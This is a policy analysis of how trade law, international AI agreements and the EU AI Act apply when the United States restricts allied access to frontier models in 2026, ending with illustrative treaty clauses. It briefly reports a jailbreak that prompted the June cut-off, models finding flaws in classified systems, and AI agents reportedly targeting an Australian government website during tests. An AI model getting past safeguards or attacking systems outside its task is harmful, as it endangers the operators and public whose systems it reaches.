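Article XXI(b) of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or to goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or take place during war or another "emergency in international relations". The GATS exception is similar, but its military clause covers only services that supply a military establishment, and members must inform the WTO's services council of any measures they take under it.

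The United States maintains that each country judges matters of its own security for itself. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) said this had been the American position for more than 70 years. Early practice gives this position some support. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the other governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. One delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security.

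The drafting records give Washington less support. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 1947 statement in which the American delegate warned against an exception so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes "under the guise of security".

No panel interpreted Article XXI until *Russia–Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and, later, Kyrgyzstan. The goods had to enter through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some of them altogether. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan could ask for exceptions to the ban, but Russia had granted none, according to the panel's report (WTO, 2019). Russia did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules. It argued that the panel had no power to go further once Russia invoked Article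 XXI. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could make no findings on the matter.

The panel rejected that argument because the three situations listed in Article XXI(b) would limit nothing if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. A panel must therefore determine independently whether there was a war or emergency, and whether the government acted during it. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to military or public-order interests.

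A government has more freedom after that point. It may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. Its measures must also bear a plausible relation to those interests. If they do, the government decides whether the measures are necessary. Russia met these requirements because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict with Ukraine and the restrictions concerned the border between the two countries. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report three weeks after it was published.

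In a 2020 case, another panel found that part of Saudi Arabia's defence failed the plausibility test. The panel accepted that the Saudi break in relations with Qatar was an emergency and that the government could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no connection between the emergency and the Saudi failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes.

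In December 2022 the United States lost separate cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. It had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium in 2018, citing the effect of imports on national security. The panels found that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was not an emergency comparable in seriousness to war. Third World Network reports that the panels found unjustified breaches of both American tariff commitments and Article I. The United States lost partly because it had exempted some countries from the tariffs, which breached Article I.

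Later that month a panel ruled on an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labeled as coming from China. The United States cited China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy, but the panel decided that relations had not deteriorated enough to constitute an emergency. The ruling is a bad precedent for justifying chip controls by citing general tension between the United States and China.

### How the exception would apply to AI

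The United States could most easily justify refusing chips to a Chinese military laboratory, because Article XXI covers goods that supply a military establishment directly or indirectly. Refusing them to a Chinese hospital or online shop would be harder to justify. The government could argue that chips sold to civilian companies may end up in military hands, but if that possibility alone were enough, the clause would also cover steel, trucks and most computers.

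Much would then depend on whether relations with China amounted to an emergency. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, suggested that the United States could meet the 2019 definition because that definition includes "heightened tension or crisis". The post conceded that this might be a minority view, and the 2022 panels took a stricter view. A future panel would not have to follow them, and could consider events since then, including cyberattacks that involved AI.

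A licence requirement for Britain or Canada is different, because the United States has no comparable conflict with either. It would have to argue that the emergency concerned a third country and that chips might reach that country through an ally. The exception does not rule out this argument. Russia restricted goods going to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan because of its conflict with Ukraine. But the United States would have to explain its reasoning, and it gave almost none in the June 2026 letter about Fable 5. It might not have needed the exception for that letter, since it probably had no GATS obligation to breach.

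Exempting allies could help or hurt a security defence. If Britain and Japan can prevent diversion and a country that still needs licences can't, exempting them makes the measure look more like a security policy. If two countries have the same controls and the government exempts only the one that signed a trade deal, a panel might suspect a commercial motive.

### China's complaint about chip controls

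On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel reports, China began a WTO case against American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China cited GATT Articles I, X and XI as well as agreements on investment and intellectual property. Its only GATS claim was under Article VI, on domestic regulation, and not under the rules on equal treatment or market access. This fits Adlung's view that those rules offer little protection from export restrictions.

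Article X requires members to publish their trade rules and administer them uniformly. A complainant could use it against controls that officials impose through private letters. But the publication duty covers only rules of general application, which may not include a letter to one company.

Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China argued the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations, and USTR (2023) repeated its reservation about national security in its reply to Taiwan. The case, DS615, is still officially pending, but USTR's entry shows no request for a panel, so no one has ruled on whether the chip controls are lawful.

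China may have little reason to go further. A panel report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. An American appeal therefore sends a ruling into a "legal void" (Farge and Blenkinsop, 2022, *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*).

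The United States gave notice of such appeals in the steel cases in January 2023. The law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* concluded that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely and left the tariffs in place. Washington also appealed the Hong Kong ruling, according to the metals-trading company metaljunction. The US government says it wants WTO members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI instead. Adopting one would require the support of many governments that have argued for outside review.

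An ally that copies an American restriction may face a legal risk that the United States does not. The EU, Japan, Britain and China have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. If China challenged Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, Japan could not escape a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

### What the rules change in practice

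WTO rules affect how governments justify and draft access restrictions more than they help a refused customer obtain a chip or model. Even with a working appeal system, the process is too slow to help in a sudden cut-off. A complainant must normally allow 60 days for consultations before it can ask for a panel, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. Ukraine's case took more than two and a half years. A ruling also applies to future conduct, and the usual penalty for ignoring it is retaliation by the complaining state, which does not help a company that has already lost its supplier. Only governments can bring cases, so Anthropic's British customers could not have done so.

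World trade rules have a clearer influence on how controls are drafted. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, they required licences by type of equipment and did not name China. This made the measures easier to defend as neutral security controls, although Japan simplified licensing for a long list of friendly countries. Diplomacy was another reason for the wording. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act requires officials to describe their restrictions in terms of security, so a rule's wording is weak evidence that its drafters were worried about the WTO.

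Trade law has sometimes opened up the supply of an important material. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged Chinese export quotas on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China defended the quotas as conservation measures, lost the final appeal in 2014, and removed them at the start of 2015. That case differed from a dispute over AI chips because China had not claimed a security exception and the Appellate Body was still working.

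A dispute between Japan and South Korea more closely resembles the case of an ally that loses access. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and displays, and the next month it removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. South Korea filed a WTO complaint that September and obtained a panel in 2020, but the panel never ruled. In March 2023, after the two governments began to settle a wider quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan lifted the restrictions on the chemicals and South Korea withdrew its complaint. Japan restored South Korea to the trusted list that July.

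## Frontier-AI agreements and what they promise about access

America's allies have relied mostly on diplomacy to seek access to frontier models, much as South Korea regained easier access to Japanese chemicals through a political settlement. Between June and November 2026, they raised the subject at a G7 summit, joined an American supply-chain initiative and signed two international statements on AI safety. They could have sought three kinds of promise from the United States: access to a model for their companies or testers, notice before they lost that access, and consultation so that they could object beforehand. As far as is publicly known, they obtained none of these.

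### The trusted-partner proposal

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June, three days after the US directive against Anthropic. At the opening dinner, delegates from several countries spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. Another source expected no statement on this when the leaders discussed technology on 17 June.

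If the United States exempted Germany as a whole, every German company could use the models, though Washington would probably still want to check who owned each company. The German government could complain on behalf of all of them if the exemption ended. If Washington instead exempted companies one by one, Siemens might qualify while its smaller suppliers did not. A company on the list would have a reason to please Washington, even when its own government wanted something else.

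The allies argued that wider access would help them build stronger cyber-defences against rivals, especially China, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. At the time, no European bank had access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the EU wanted to study the model's implications. The argument is weaker for widely used software, because if an American bank finds a flaw in a program that German banks also use, the maker's fix protects them all. It is stronger for software that only an ally uses, such as a national payment system, because American defenders have little reason to search it for flaws.

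The exploratory talks produced no agreement. Two weeks later the United States withdrew its licence requirement for both models, so there was no longer a ban to grant exemptions from. Some foreign organisations might still get Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the company and the administration were continuing the programme, which Anthropic had said would add 150 organisations across more than 15 countries. This would come close to the company version of the trusted-partner idea, except that the Commerce Department could restrict access again.

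The subject also came up before the NATO summit in Ankara in July. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. But in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the issue.

The US licence requirement for frontier models ended on 30 June, but the government has also made informal requests to limit access. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and in September the White House asked developers to hold back new models from British testers. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) claimed in October that US controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks. This is wrong about the formal rules, but more defensible if informal requests count as controls.

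### Pax Silica and the EU–US dialogue

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The EU joined it in late June, while the directive against Anthropic was still in force. According to Reiners, France objected to joining until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines.

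Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he returned without even an informal one. The EU kept some freedom over what it sells, but the guarantee about export controls is informal, so the EU cannot enforce it.

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are exaggerated, because Washington could coerce its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to shut down their services. He describes the June directive as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak. That may reassure governments that worry about deliberate pressure, but losing a model to a hasty decision would harm a hospital just as much. A duty to give notice would be most useful against hasty decisions, because officials would have to wait or at least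 explain the emergency.

He also argues that a guarantee would serve American interests. Washington wants European support in breaking China's hold on critical minerals, and it wants foreign customers to build on American technology. Without a guarantee, Canada and the EU have begun looking for ways to strengthen their joint bargaining position and for alternatives to American AI.

A separate EU-US technology dialogue was still at an early stage on 1 July, when an EU delegation was in the United States to settle what it would cover, how often officials would meet and at what level. Axios expected the agenda to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which seems to rule out weakening the AI Act in return for access to models. Reiners reported no guarantee from any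 of these contacts by October.

Other partners have asked to take part in American decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should join the process so that governments apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for consultation, which would constrain the United States less than guaranteed access because Washington could still decide against its partners. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said governments were concluding that they should join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible and build without them elsewhere.

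### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control at the United Nations on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. Among them are the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

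The Call asks companies to introduce mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess its risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories mention access for ordinary users only indirectly, by saying that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries "in access to the benefits of AI".

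The third request comes closest to a duty of consultation. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A Kenyan company that lost access to an American model would have no claim under this proposal. Even if the institution existed, it would convene states when a model became powerful enough, and might not do so when a government restricted access to that model. The Call is not binding and does not set thresholds or create an agency.

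### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris on 9 November that ended with a joint declaration by governments and AI companies. About fifty people took part, including the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The US government did not sign. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that China, Google and Meta were also missing.

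The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of the declaration's signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil-society signatories and one company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement was open to new endorsements and officials were updating it. This may explain the extra states but not the missing company.

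The wording varies too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not. A treaty would normally have one authentic text and an official record of its parties. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding.

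Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets the US government test a model first could cite the quoted phrase to justify making a foreign tester wait.

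A country that cannot test a model may still learn from countries that can. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Officials in Sierra Leone could then compare models they have never been able to examine. But governments may treat results about cyberattacks as sensitive, and those results mattered most in the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

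The declaration comes closest to promising notice in its section on early warnings. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI systems and other signs of serious harm. Under this wording, Anthropic might tell the British government about a dangerous jailbreak. The wording does not cover advance notice to Britain if the US government, which has not signed, decides to restrict the model in response. The developers also commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, but the declaration does not mention warning the people who depend on them.

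Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Regulators could make the promises about testing and disclosure more reliable, but could not give customers a right to a model, because none of the signatories promised one. France and Canada both have developers among the signatories and could have promised each other access to Mistral's and Cohere's models, but the statement includes no such promise.

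### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026. It dates from May 2024, when the two governments said they intended to have their AI safety institutes work together (Government of Canada, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*). According to the new text, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published, they will develop compatible security standards, share more information and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

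Compatible standards could eventually support mutual recognition of security practices, which might reduce repeat testing for developers but would not require them to supply either country. Coordinated evaluations also depend on what developers allow. The British institute tests American models under voluntary agreements, so it would probably need a developer's consent before Canadian staff could join a test. If the US government had restricted the model, a licence might be necessary as well.

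The two governments plan to share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore reach close allies quickly. The partnership text contains no provision for any of them to give warning of a new restriction.

| Agreement or talks | Does the US government take part? | Access | Notice or consultation |
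|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner talks | Yes | Discussed; nothing agreed | None reported |
| Pax Silica | Yes, as leader | No guarantee for the EU | None reported |
| EU–US technology dialogue | Yes | Expected on the agenda in July 2026 | Regular meetings planned |
| Call for Control | No | Asks companies to admit qualified evaluators | Incident reports; a possible body to convene states |
| Paris Call | Attended but did not sign | Conditional support for independent evaluation | Incident reports; a possible cooperation mechanism |
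| UK–Canada partnership | No | None promised | Regular exchanges on capabilities and risks |

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Unlike these agreements, the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over companies. It applies to any developer (a "provider" in the Act) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the US AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed weights. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

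Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission's AI Office can test the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

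Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request under any of the three articles risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers depend on the model being on the EU market. If an American developer offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission cannot use Article 92 to obtain it. Even a small European release might change this, because the Act covers commercial supply even when the customer pays nothing. If Anthropic gave a restricted model to a few European banks, the Commission could argue that the company had placed it on the market. The prospect of an evaluation might make a developer, or the US government, more reluctant to let the banks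 have it.

### When US law bars the evaluators

Suppose the Commission asks an American developer to give six evaluators in Brussels, five EU citizens and one American, access to its model. The Commerce Department then sends the developer a letter with the same wording as the one of 12 June, which required a licence for any foreign destination and for any foreign person anywhere. The developer needs a licence to give the five Europeans access because of their nationality, and to give the American access because she is in Brussels. If the team flies to California, the American can start work without a licence, but the others still cannot. A French colleague with permanent residence in the United States could join her, because US export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

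The developer could try to satisfy both laws by applying for a licence. US officials could grant one for the evaluators alone, much as they exempted listed organisations from the controls on Mythos 5 in late June. The decision might still come after the Commission's deadline for its request, since US rules allow up to 90 days, and longer in some cases. The Commission sets that deadline itself and could extend it.

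If the US government refused a licence, the Commission could appoint American experts to test the model in the United States. The AI Act requires such experts to be competent and independent of any provider, but not to be European. The experts could probably send a table of scores to Brussels without a licence, but they might need one to send working attack code written by the model. The Commission would also have to rely on the experts for tests it could not attend.

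The developer might offer documents instead. Article 91 covers records of the developer's own tests, and many of these would contain no controlled technology. But the Commission need not accept this offer, because it can order an evaluation when it finds the documents insufficient.

| Commission power | Effect of a US licence rule covering every foreign person | Can the provider obey both laws? |
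|---|---|---|
| Request documents (Article 91) | May require a licence for some technical details | Usually, if the documents contain no controlled technology |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Bars foreign evaluators, and Americans working abroad | Only with a licence or with US experts working in the United States |
| Restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93) | None, because US law does not require the provider to sell in Europe | Yes |

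A developer that cannot find such a solution would probably obey US law. A company that wilfully breaks US export law faces criminal prosecution, and its managers can face up to 20 years in prison, while a breach of Article 92 exposes the company to a fine. The AI Act has no exception for foreign export law. The Commission must still consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and the developer could ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce it, arguing that US law left it no choice.

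Withdrawing the model from Europe would avoid most future conflict. It is less clear whether the Commission could still demand to evaluate a model withdrawn only a week earlier. If the developer refused, the Commission could also ask for a restriction under Article 93, on the grounds that it could not assess the risk. The developer might challenge this in court, because a failure to test a model is not evidence that it is dangerous. Either way, European users would lose access to the model, even if neither government had wanted to keep it from them.

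This conflict remains hypothetical. The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, a month after the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the start of July the Commission was negotiating to join a company's programme, Project Glasswing, rather than enforcing a right to inspect. Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission hoped to obtain Mythos through the programme and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

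### The request to withhold models from Britain

Britain is the clearest case of an allied tester losing access. It has no equivalent of Article 92, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which worked well for several years. Britain was among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos at first, according to Stanciuc, while EU institutions were still publicly demanding access.

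In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. The request appears to have been informal, like the one to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, so there was no published rule for Britain to challenge.

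In a letter that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model. Mint concludes that the company appears to have followed the White House's request. That is plausible, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for limiting the model to American organisations, in which case AISI would not have received it even without the request. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

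A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This reason has some merit. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Anyone else with Mythos might find them too, and the model could be stolen or leaked from an ally's agency. Repairing the systems first would make sharing it less risky.

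The official said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". Britain's earlier access does not necessarily contradict him, since AISI could test a model before its public release but still get access after the Americans. The June executive order also envisages developers giving the US government access before other trusted partners. If he is right, the September request enforced an existing order of priority that Britain either had not noticed or had not minded.

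Britain objects that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British hospitals and banks also have flaws that a new model could expose, and their defenders lose time while AISI waits. AI agents reportedly targeted an Australian government website, among other systems, during recent tests, so failures in American testing can harm allies directly. The United States may lose something as well, since AISI has tested models jointly with its American counterpart and might find a weakness that the Americans had missed.

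The two positions are compatible if the American review is short. A two-week delay would let the US government make urgent repairs and still leave Britain time to test a model before the public could use it. But the reported request set no end date and applied until the US government had completed its own tests. Britain could not speed up those tests or check whether they had finished.

In October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that he did not name all of them, so his announcement does not establish that Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 or that the White House had withdrawn its request. Google was not one of the two companies that had reportedly received the request, so AISI's work on Gemini is weak evidence that the White House had changed its position. Ministers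 have never confirmed that AISI lost access to frontier models more widely.

Narayan attributed the result to conversations with the United States and a long relationship built on trust. He also said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Two of the companies involved, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call in November, as did Britain, according to the Dutch list. A similar American request would not breach the declaration, because its promise of independent evaluation is subject to existing arrangements and the United States has not signed.

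## Legal design choices for combining national and common rules

When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers, Britain had no agreement that it could accuse the United States of breaking. An agreement that provided grounds for such a complaint would have to satisfy both producer states, which have authority over a leading developer or chipmaker and want to be able to stop its sales, and buyer states, which depend on those sales and want to know when they might lose them. Negotiators would have to settle the clauses on access and suspension together, because a promise of access gives buyers little protection if another clause lets the producer suspend it without giving a reason.

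### What triggers control

| Trigger | Earliest use | Main cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Covers large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones | Developers of large models |
| Capability in tests | After training, often just before release | Members need agreed tests and access for testers | Producers that keep their tests classified |
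| A government names the model | Any time | Nobody can plan for it | Buyers and developers |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, but they can ask about computing power beforehand. The threshold would have to rise over time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. That rate means tenfold growth in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold could be out of date before a treaty entered into force.

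Fable 5's compute and capabilities would not have predicted the June cut-off. The model had the same abilities on 12 June as at its launch three days earlier, but researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Members therefore need a way to assess flaws in safeguards as well as the models themselves, such as the jailbreak score that Anthropic and other companies are drafting. They could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must report and tests to decide which models a member may restrict, and restrict models by name only in emergencies. This would require testers who can deliver results within weeks, and a producer with classified tests would have to share at least the scores.

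### Who qualifies for access

Members could admit whole states or list approved companies, the two options diplomats raised at the G7 summit. Admitting whole states is easier to administer, but a company list gives the producer more control.

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, objects that "trusted partner" is a political label rather than a level of access. The label does not specify whether the partner may use a model without its safeguards, for how long, or for what purpose.

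Checking individual users is the most precise option. But a buyer would have to give a foreign government the names of the people who defend its power grid and hospitals, and that list would be useful to an attacker. If the buyer checked these people itself and kept their names secret, the producer would have to trust the buyer's checks.

Members could combine the options by opening the public version of a model to everyone in a member state and reserving less protected versions for users who pass a check. Anthropic already separates Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in roughly this way.

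### Right, presumption or favour

Suppose a Dutch hospital wants to use an American model. If access is a favour, American officials can refuse or withdraw it without explanation. If there is a presumption of access, they must approve the hospital's application unless they find a specific reason to refuse. If Dutch users have a right of access, the hospital needs no application, and the US government has to justify any restriction to the Netherlands.

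Producers would resist a right most strongly, but they might accept a presumption for models because they already use presumptions in chip licensing. The presumption's value would depend on a deadline, since officials can otherwise delay an application for months without refusing it. If silence counted as approval after 30 days, security agencies would complain that they lacked time to investigate, and they might refuse difficult cases to be safe.

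A right of access would usually bind only the producer's government. The United States could promise not to stop Anthropic from serving a foreign hospital, but Anthropic could still raise its price or retire the model. Forcing a company to supply foreign customers would require a much more intrusive law.

### Notice and suspension

A producer can warn buyers before it restricts a model, tell them at the same time or explain afterwards. Early warning gives a hospital time to switch to another system. It also spreads news of a flaw among several governments before the developer has fixed it, and a leak could help attackers. A workable clause would therefore treat urgent cases separately:

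> *Illustrative wording only*
>
> 1. A Party that intends to restrict another Party's access to a covered model, whether by law, order or request to a developer, shall give that Party ten working days' written notice and shall consult it if asked.
> 2. If delay would create a serious and immediate danger, the Party may suspend access at once. It shall notify the other Parties within 24 hours and explain its reasons within 72 hours. It may leave out details that would help an attacker.
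> 3. An urgent suspension shall be no wider than the danger requires. It ends after 14 days unless the Party consults the others and renews it with written reasons.
> 4. Users listed in the Annex shall keep supervised access unless that access would itself create the danger.

The words "request to a developer" extend the clause to informal pressure. If the clause omitted them, the White House could have made its September request without notifying Britain.

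Under this wording, the United States could still have acted on 12 June. It would have had to give its allies reasons by 15 June, the day G7 leaders met in Evian. Unless Washington renewed it, the suspension would have ended on 26 June, only four days before the controls were lifted. For most customers, the duty to keep the suspension narrow would have mattered more than the time limit.

Security agencies would resist giving reasons because these might reveal how they learned of the danger. Regular meetings would be less demanding. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Meyers and Calcara, 2026) recommended a structured EU–US dialogue to reduce the risk of "policy surprises", along with joint planning for possible crises. It was published in April, two months before the cut-off. Officials who had rehearsed a suspension together would at least know whom to call, but a dialogue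 would not oblige anyone to delay a suspension.

### Hospitals, infrastructure and safety testers

Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders even when a government restricts general access. These users need different kinds of access. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records can keep using an older version or one that refuses all security work. A team defending a power grid may need the same ability that alarmed the producer. Safety testers need the flawed model itself, sometimes without safeguards, and can work on it in a closed facility.

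The exemptions have to be in place before an emergency. The UN Security Council did this in 2022 when it exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in advance, so that aid groups would not need permission for each payment. For AI, the developer would have to mark the exempt accounts beforehand, including those that reach its model through another company's cloud platform. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers of the major platforms lost access to Anthropic's models at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

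Buyers could also ask for a copy of an older model's weights to keep in a secure facility in their own country. Developers would resist because they could not recall the copy and someone might steal it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which requires the ability to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A buyer's hospital network is unlikely to be more secure than a developer's systems.

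Using published weights avoids this dispute, but the buyer has to pay for the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve the model, well above the minimum needed to hold one copy in memory.

### Onward transfer

Members could require the producing country's consent for every transfer, as AUKUS does when American defence items go beyond approved users, or they could share access freely among themselves and require consent only for transfers to outsiders. The first option protects the producing country but is slow, because a German company that adapts an American model would have to wait for US approval before sharing it with a Dutch supplier. The second helps companies inside the group but makes each member depend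 on the others' checks.

When customers use a model over a network, the rule becomes a duty for providers to know their customers. Ansari considers such checks feasible in the near term, but a customer that one provider rejects could split its work among others unless the providers shared their records.

Drafters must also decide whether the rule covers a model's outputs. A rule limited to a short list of dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, would be easier to obey than one covering every output.

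### Recognition of tests and licences

Members can recognise one another's certificates, tests or licences. Certificates are the least controversial. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and monitor its performance. According to CEPA, private bodies audit companies against the standard, and a second standard from 2025 sets requirements for those auditors. Many national accreditation bodies, which supervise such auditors, already belong to mutual recognition arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership in such an arrangement as a sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders.

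These certificates could save companies paperwork, but they show that a developer manages risk in an orderly way, not that its model is safe to release. A member deciding whether to restrict a model needs test results. To recognise another member's results, it has to know which version the testers used, how hard they tried to get past the safeguards and whether they had enough time. Developers would welcome fewer repeat tests, but independent testers might not, because every member could then end up relying on the same weak test.

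Recognition of licences requires the largest concession from producing countries. If the United States had to accept Canada's approval of a customer, a Canadian mistake could give the wrong customer access to an American model. A compromise would give the producing country ten days to veto an approval, with reasons. It could then no longer block a customer by failing to respond.

### The security exception

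The broadest security exception lets each member decide when its security requires departing from the agreement, a right the United States claims under world trade law. Such a clause would excuse almost any decision to cut off access. Producer countries would probably not join an agreement with no security exception.

Copying the defence and national security exclusions from existing AI laws into an agreement would not help much, because the agreement would cover routine safety duties but not the orders most likely to end foreign access. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that these exclusions recur across the laws it covers. The rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

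A middle version could follow the WTO panels, which review whether an emergency exists but leave the government some freedom in responding to it:

> *This wording is only illustrative.*
>
> 1. A Party may take any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests against:
>    - theft or diversion of a covered model;
>    - use of a covered model in a serious cyberattack or to develop a weapon of mass destruction; or
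>    - armed conflict.
> 2. A review panel may decide whether the stated danger exists and whether the measure plausibly relates to it. The panel may not decide whether the measure was necessary.
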